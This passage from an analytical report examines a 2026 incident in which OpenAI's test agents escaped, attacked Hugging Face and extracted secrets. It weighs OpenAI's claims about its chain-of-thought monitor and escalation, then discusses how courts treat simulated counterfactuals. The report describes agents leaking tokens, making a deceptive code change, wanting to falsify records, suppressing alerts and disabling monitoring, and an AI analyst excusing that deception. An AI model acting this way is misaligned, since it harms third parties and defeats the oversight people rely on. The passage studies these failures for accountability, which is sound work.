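A monitor that only reads does not affect the agents until somebody acts on an alert. Replaying the record is therefore a fair test up to that point, as long as the agents would not have known about the monitor. This makes the third claim easier to test than the other two.

It is also plausible. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so the monitor could have taken two days to notice something and still given a day's warning. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one noted that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". They might have written less if they had expected anyone to read it, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even when they wanted to falsify the record of their actions.

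But the claim is about the monitor OpenAI was using in late August. OpenAI says that for its investigation it improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". It does not say how much of that improvement went into the deployed version. Waymo reruns takeovers with the software in use that day. OpenAI could similarly test the monitor as it stood on 7 July, when it was already using the monitor on much of its other work but not on these tests. If that version also gives a day's warning, the claim depends little on hindsight.

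The missing false-alarm rate is more important. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, the security team gets 200 false alerts, which take 100 hours to check at half an hour each. If it wrongly flags one run in 10,000, the team gets only two. Many other alerts would be correct but minor, because agents often cheat in small ways, such as looking up answers online.

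Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) casts doubt on how well such monitoring works, because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, found that AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or missed key details. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because explaining how hundreds of agents interacted is much harder than noticing that one of them is attacking another company. One of the investigators' examples is more worrying. An AI analyst played down an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code, and a second analyst defended this partly because other agents had approved the change. A monitor that accepted such excuses might not raise an alarm even if it read everything.

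### From detection to intervention

An alert prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. OpenAI had several warnings before and during the incident, and its own account shows what happened to each:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know how significant this was |
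| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |

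Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert, which is the evidence hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's third claim. The tool worked, and staff correctly identified the cause, including the message board, yet they let the run continue. They intervened in July, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

To prevent the attack, four things had to happen: the monitor had to detect the activity, the alert had to reach someone with the authority to act, that person had to decide to stop the agents, and the stop had to work. The probability of preventing the attack is the product of the four, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose they are 95%, 90%, 50% and 80%:

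0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.34

These figures are invented, but they show where improvement would matter most. A perfect monitor whose alerts always arrived would raise the result only from 34% to 40%. If staff stopped the agents 90% of the time instead of 50%, it would rise to 62% with no change to the monitor. OpenAI's claim covers only the first two steps. OpenAI does not claim that the security team would have stopped the run, and one decision in June is too little evidence to estimate how likely that was.

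The Tempe crash had a similar weak point, because Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to brake when the software did not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact, but the actual operator was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked the recordings.

### OpenAI's reply

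OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on ways to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

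The new rule addresses the weakest step, because staff now need a reason to let the agents continue instead of a reason to stop them. Had it been in force on 27 June, it would probably have led to a pause, since the alert was genuine. That assumes the system would have classed the alert as severe and staff would not have dismissed it as normal for a hacking test, which may be roughly how they saw it at the time. Half an hour is fast enough if the warning comes a day ahead.

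The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. Researchers who lose a day's work to an unnecessary pause will press for a higher threshold, and staff who have cleared 50 false alerts may clear the next one too quickly. This is another reason for OpenAI to publish the monitor's false-alarm rate.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used its models for free in their analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. This unusually generous access let them establish independently how the agents had cooperated and why they joined the attack.

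It did not allow them to confirm OpenAI's claims about safeguards. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. They could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but does not say that these advisers tested any of the three claims.

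The investigators' data would not have been enough for a full test. The transcripts came from agents that had used the message board or shown other signs of involvement. Running a monitor on them could show what it detects but not its false-alarm rate, because they include no sample of uninvolved agents. The transcripts also lack the exact time of each action. The investigators reconstructed approximate times, which may be accurate enough to check a warning of several days but might not be for one of little more than 24 hours.

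### What an independent rerun would need

An outside team could test the monitor without running any dangerous model. It would need the July and August versions, the alert thresholds used with each, and complete transcripts with exact times from both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and a random sample of those that did not. The team would feed the transcripts to each version in chronological order, without revealing later events, and record when it first raised an alert serious enough to page someone. The difference between the two versions' results would show how much the claim depends on later improvements. The team should also test the August version on misbehaviour its developers had not studied, because a monitor tuned to one attack may miss others.

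Testing the other two claims requires new runs, because the instructions and the reviewer change what the agents do. Ideally the team would run many groups of agents with and without each safeguard, using the original research model in a sealed copy of the test environment that includes the message board. Counting groups that attempt a break-in would be more useful than counting individual agents. OpenAI has locked away the original model but has not said it deleted it, so the experiment may still be possible. However, running it would mean restarting a model that has already broken out once, so the company may reasonably refuse. Using a similar model would be safer but would give weaker evidence about what happened in July.

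Staff decisions are the hardest part to recreate, because everyone at OpenAI now knows what the June alert meant. The company could instead run unannounced drills that mix realistic attacks with false alarms, and count how often the people on call stop the right run in time. The drills would replace the invented 50% with a measured figure for the next incident, though they could not establish what the staff would have done in July.

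## How do courts treat a simulated version of an accident?

OpenAI's claims about its safeguards may soon come before a court. How much a simulation helps a company in court depends on what the company is trying to prove. American law matters most here because Uber, Waymo and OpenAI are American companies and the main incidents happened in the United States.

### Illustration or proof

In *People v. Duenas* (2012), the Supreme Court of California upheld the use of a computer animation at the trial of a man who had shot a sheriff's deputy. The court distinguished an animation, which only illustrates what a witness says, from a simulation, in which a program analyses data and reaches a conclusion. An animation must fairly and accurately represent the evidence behind it. The party offering a simulation must also show that the relevant scientists generally accept any new scientific technique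 it uses.

An illustration of an expert's calculation can look identical on a courtroom screen to a simulation offered as proof. If an expert calculates by hand that the car in the invented pedestrian crash would have hit at 13 km/h, a film of that impact is an illustration, and the other side challenges the expert's arithmetic. If a program calculates the speed, its equations and inputs are part of the proof. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, illustrative aids are not evidence, and jurors normally can't take them into the jury room.

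The highest court in Massachusetts considered a counterfactual simulation in *Commercial Union v. Boston Edison* (1992), a dispute over heating bills. An expert had used a computer model to estimate how much steam an office building should have used. The court said such a model is admissible if the computer worked properly, the inputs and equations were sufficiently complete and accurate, and the relevant scientists generally accept the program. The other side must also receive the inputs and equations in time to challenge them. Under that test, a company that relied on a figure like Waymo's 14 mph would have to hand over the distances and response times, which Waymo has not published.

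### What a judge asks of the method

In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert who presents a simulation to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had left these requirements for jurors to weigh. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated that the judge must find that each requirement is more likely than not met.

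Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about a drug and birth defects, judges assessing whether an expert's method is reliable can consider whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether any standards control its use, and whether other experts accept it. The list is flexible, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the court extended the judge's duty to check reliability to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

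Waymo's NIEON model would do well on peer review. Its error rate is harder to establish, since Waymo gave no margin of error for its 14 mph figure. A judge could also accept a model for one kind of accident and reject it for another. ReD's published tests involve other vehicles, so an expert would have to justify using it for a child stepping into the road.

State courts do not all follow *Daubert*. In *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert's counterfactual about a company's profits. The company, a small maker of dental implants, said it would have become a market leader if the university had not mishandled a clinical trial, and its expert put the lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion. The court found this too speculative because the expert had no sound basis for comparing the company with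 much larger firms, even though the arithmetic was easy to follow.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it does not cover other witnesses who report what a program concluded. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence.

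The proposal has stalled. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and many people thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May the advisory committee revised the draft but chose not to publish it for further comment. In June the committee above it took no action, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

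The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead, but it defines this as a machine-based system that can make predictions for objectives set by humans. That arguably includes a program that only solves the braking formula. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional cases a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

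Most crash simulations will reach court through an expert, so Rule 707 would seldom govern them. Its draft notes are still a sensible checklist of what judges should consider: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. A research licence that excluded an opponent's paid expert, as ReD's might, would count against the company on access.

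### Causation and reasonable care

A person who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Simulations can address either point, but each point needs a different simulation.

For causation, courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The rerun should therefore change only the careless act. Suppose someone injured in a collision like the one in Santa Monica argues that the car approached too fast. The relevant rerun would use the same software at a lower speed. Waymo's comparison does not address that argument, because its human driver approaches at the same speed that the claimant calls careless.

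Comparing the software with a human driver is more useful to the company if the claimant argues that the software braked too late. If an attentive driver could not have braked sooner, that is evidence that the software's braking was reasonable. The evidence is not conclusive, because a jury might expect more of a machine that has better sensors and monitors the road continuously. For the Tempe crash, simulating an attentive driver in place of Uber's operator was the right way to test causation, because one of the alleged failures was that the operator wasn't watching the road.

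Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. A court that accepted Davis's figures for speeding cars would find that speeding caused the collision if keeping to the limit had a 76% chance of preventing it, but not if the chance was 3%, although it could be wrong in either case.

Reasonable care depends on what the defendant could have known beforehand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is careless if

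*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, *P* should be the size of the reduction.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would have had a 95% chance of stopping a particular accident that caused a $100 million loss. If the company should have expected such an accident once in 10,000 years, the safeguard would have saved about $9,500 a year on average, so leaving it out was not careless under the formula. If the company should have expected one every ten years, the average saving was $9.5 million a year and leaving it out was careless. The rerun gives 95% in both cases. To test causation, the rerun has to keep the facts of the accident that happened, a step Pearl calls abduction, but judging whether the company was careless requires a forecast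 made without those facts.

A company also cannot defend itself merely by showing that others were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after failing to receive weather forecasts by radio. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

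### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

This standard covers more than the last second before a crash, so a company would struggle to meet it with NIEON alone. But the Act does not specify a reaction time or approach speed, so someone still has to choose the driver model.

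The standard guides decisions about which vehicles to allow on the road, but compensation follows different rules. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally has to pay, whether or not anyone was careless. The insurer could not refuse to pay an injured pedestrian simply because a careful human driver would also have hit them, though it could still argue that the pedestrian was partly to blame.

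### When a company proves that a safeguard works

A simulation in which a new safeguard prevents an old accident helps a company show that it has fixed the problem. It also helps the injured person, because it suggests that the company could have prevented the accident. If that person claims the product's design was defective, the same simulation may provide the safer alternative design that many American courts require them to identify.

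Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use a later measure, such as a repair that would have made the harm less likely, to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might delay repairs for fear that a jury would hold the repairs against them. The judge may admit evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes the point, proving that the precaution was feasible. If an engineer testifies that nothing more could have been done, the judge may therefore allow that evidence.

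The protection has gaps that matter for simulations. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover tests a manufacturer ran after a crash, because a test is not a repair. A court that follows this decision could exclude evidence of a software update but admit the simulation showing that the update would have worked. The rule also does not cover safeguards that existed before the accident, such as the Volvo emergency braking that Uber had switched off. Uber settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no jury had to consider that braking in a claim by them.

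State rules also differ. California's rule bars evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of negligence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, deliberately left them out or removed them during testing, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

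The state may not need a counterfactual to support its claim that OpenAI misled people. That claim depends on what the company told the public and what it was doing at the time. Evidence that a safeguard would have failed in July would not make a false assurance true. Foreseeability also depends on what OpenAI knew before the attack, which a rerun with hindsight can't show.

OpenAI's claims about its production instructions, automatic reviewer and monitor could still help either side. The state wants court orders that change how OpenAI operates. If OpenAI can show that its safeguards now work, it can argue that such orders are unnecessary. But the same evidence supports the allegation that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without protections it already had. Since all three safeguards existed in some form before the attack, OpenAI would find it hard to exclude evidence of them as later repairs,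 although it might exclude evidence of improvements it made afterwards.

The state could also challenge the monitor, because replaying July's transcripts through it assumes that the agents would have left it running. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own statement in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

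Which incidents are rerun could matter too. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A safeguard that would have stopped the Hugging Face attack might have failed in many of the others, so a judge deciding whether OpenAI still needs supervision would learn more from rerunning every incident than from rerunning that attack alone.

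No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. After *The T.J. Hooper*, that would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

### How imagined alternatives affect blame

Wells and Gavanski (1989), in *Mental Simulation of Causality*, tested how people assign blame when they can picture a different outcome. Participants read about a taxi driver who refused to take a couple, who then drove themselves and died when their car went off a collapsed bridge. In one version the taxi got across safely, and in the other it went off the bridge too. Participants rated the refusal as more of a cause of the deaths when the taxi had got across. A company's argument that a human driver would also have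 crashed resembles the second version, so it could reduce how much a jury blames the company even if the company was careless.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge whether someone took enough care. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group saw much the same evidence, but was told that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Instructions meant to counter hindsight made no significant difference in a third group. A simulation in which a safeguard works perfectly might strengthen this effect, though the experiment did not test one.

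Animation can make jurors more accurate or mislead them. In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, Kassin and Dunn (1997) gave mock jurors a case in which the two sides disputed whether a man who fell from a building had slipped or jumped. The distance between the body and the building supported one account or the other. A neutral animation led jurors to rely more on this physical evidence, but when one side's animation contradicted it, jurors tended to follow the animation. Federal judges can exclude evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. This experiment gives them a reason to compare an animation with the physical evidence before admitting it.

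People may think this way more often about automated cars than about human drivers. De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments for *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, with 5,543 participants in total, about accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants were more likely to consider what the car could have done differently than what a human driver could have done in the same position, and they held the car's maker more liable as a result. If a company shows jurors a human doing worse, they may therefore still wonder why the car did not do better. However, all four studies measured the judgments of individuals, whereas real jurors deliberate together and usually hear from an opposing expert.
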